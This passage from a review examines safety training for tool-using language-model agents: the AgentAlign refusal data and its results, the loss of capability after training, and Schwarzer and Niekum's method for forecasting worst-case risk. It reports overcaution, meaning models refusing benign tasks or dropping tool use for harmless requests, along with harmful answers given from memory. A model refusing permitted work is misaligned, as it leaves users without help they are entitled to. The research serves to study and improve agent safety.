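Refusal can carry over from conversation to tool use, but not reliably. The share of harmful requests for which Llama-3.1-8B called the tool fell by 19.6 points, from 70% to about half. Two of the other three models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and the third produced repeated tool-call tokens. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and the tool could only read pages, so the results may not apply to payments or deletions.

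Counting tool calls alone can also miss harm. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B used the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful responses to 67.2% of them because it often answered from memory instead.

General safety tests do not reliably predict how an agent will act. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), several fine-tuned models' scores on general safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts, but the models differed clearly in their harmful behaviour as agents.

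### Safety examples with tools

The more direct approach is to include tool use in the safety data. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) generated harmful requests that require several tool calls and paired them with refusals. They also wrote legitimate requests using the same patterns of actions and paired those with completed tasks. Adding 4,010 examples from other tool-use datasets brought the total to 18,749.

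They tested three models on 176 harmful tasks and 176 corresponding benign ones:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Benign task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

The models still failed to refuse between 11% and 21% of harmful tasks. Where harmful requests are rare, most refusals would be needless, even though the rate of needless refusals looks low by comparison. The same problem arises with false alarms in braking.

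Zhang and colleagues chose the ratio of harmful to benign examples in pilot experiments. They also trained Qwen with parts of the data removed. It lost most of its ability to refuse when they removed the harmful examples, and its score on benign tasks fell from 64% to about 35% when they removed the benign examples from their own method. When they removed the 4,010 examples from other datasets, it refused more harmful tasks and more benign ones. This last test comes closest to varying the share alone, because it raised the share of harmful examples without changing the examples themselves, but it also removed some variety in ordinary tasks.

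A low rate of needless refusals does not guarantee that an agent remains useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B before and after AgentAlign training on harder tasks, which required correct sequences of tool calls. After training, the model's success rate fell from 64% to 17% on one benchmark and from 86% to 65% on another. Zhang and colleagues used different base models, so the harder tasks may not fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

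Developers can also change the options available to the agent. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) added explicit safety reasoning and made refusal a separate action. GPT-4o and GPT-5 then refused over 90% of harmful tasks, up from none, and completed 93% and 99% of benign ones. This changed the system around the models, so the results are not evidence about the share of safety examples in training data. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an earlier reinforcement learning method that also trains agents to ask users to confirm sensitive actions. A needless question usually disrupts users less than a needless refusal, but users may approve requests without reading them if the agent asks too often.

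### Would retraining the output layer be enough?

None of these experiments tested retraining the output layer alone, the language-model equivalent of classifier retraining. Bianchi and colleagues trained small additions to the attention layers, Qi and colleagues updated all of Llama-2's parameters, and Nawal and colleagues also changed internal layers.

The analogy with image classification is also weaker for language models, because their output layer has a weight vector for each token instead of each class. Words such as "I" and "cannot" are common in ordinary text and rare only at the point where the model either refuses or complies, so balancing tokens by frequency would not single out refusals. Raising the score of "cannot" everywhere would risk the same needless refusals as starting every response with "I can't".

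Retraining the output layer on matched harmful and benign tasks could still help if the features just before the response distinguish the two. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from benign inputs using features averaged over the whole input. When they applied it to the final tokens before the response, it gave low scores to harmful tasks for agents that failed to refuse. The information may therefore be present earlier in the input but too weak where the output layer uses it, although a low score from one classifier doesn't prove that the information is missing there.

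### Training for a predictable worst case

Adding safety examples may reduce the average risk without revealing how bad the worst case will be. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, address this by training models so that a small test predicts their worst behaviour in use. They build on a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025. Each test input gets a risk score, for example one based on the probability of a harmful reply, which is informative even if no failure occurs. If S(τ) is the share of inputs with a score above τ, the method assumes that among the highest scores

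ln S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

It fits this line to the highest test scores, ten in the main experiments, and extends it to predict the score that one input in n will exceed:

forecast = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast can be far too low if the test leaves out a rare kind of input that is the most dangerous. Suppose the forecast worst score is 4 and the true worst score is 8. Safety training that halves every score lowers these to 2 and 4, so the agent is safer but the forecast is still half the true value. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that lowering all scores by the same factor does not change the shape of the tail.

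The method repeatedly splits the training inputs into a small test set and a larger set representing deployment, and uses the squared error of the forecast as a loss. Training on this loss alone could make a model more dangerous, because raising the test scores also corrects a forecast that is too low. In one trial without a safeguard, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a harmful output rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore uses the gradient from a score only when following it would lower that score.

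The experiments tested the method on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on a reinforcement learning agent that had to avoid traps in a grid. In the password task, the most dangerous kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the data. A test set of 44 prompts would contain none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 would usually contain at least one. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new tasks.

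| Method | Password task | Grid task |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast only | Less than 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk directly | Less than 6 | 15 |
| Training for an accurate forecast | About 60 | 14 |
| Direct risk training, with a corrected forecast | Less than 6 | 26 |
| Forecast training, with a corrected forecast | About 75 | 52 |

In the password task, both kinds of training lowered the highest risk by about the same amount, but forecast training made the remaining risk easier to predict. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the original forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on such prompts by a factor of 3.2 for the one model trained this way.

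Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with at most 8 billion parameters and did not test language models that use tools. Their method also needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of training inputs. Their new test tasks were the same kinds as the training tasks, so the results do not show that the method would forecast a kind of emergency that the developers had never included.
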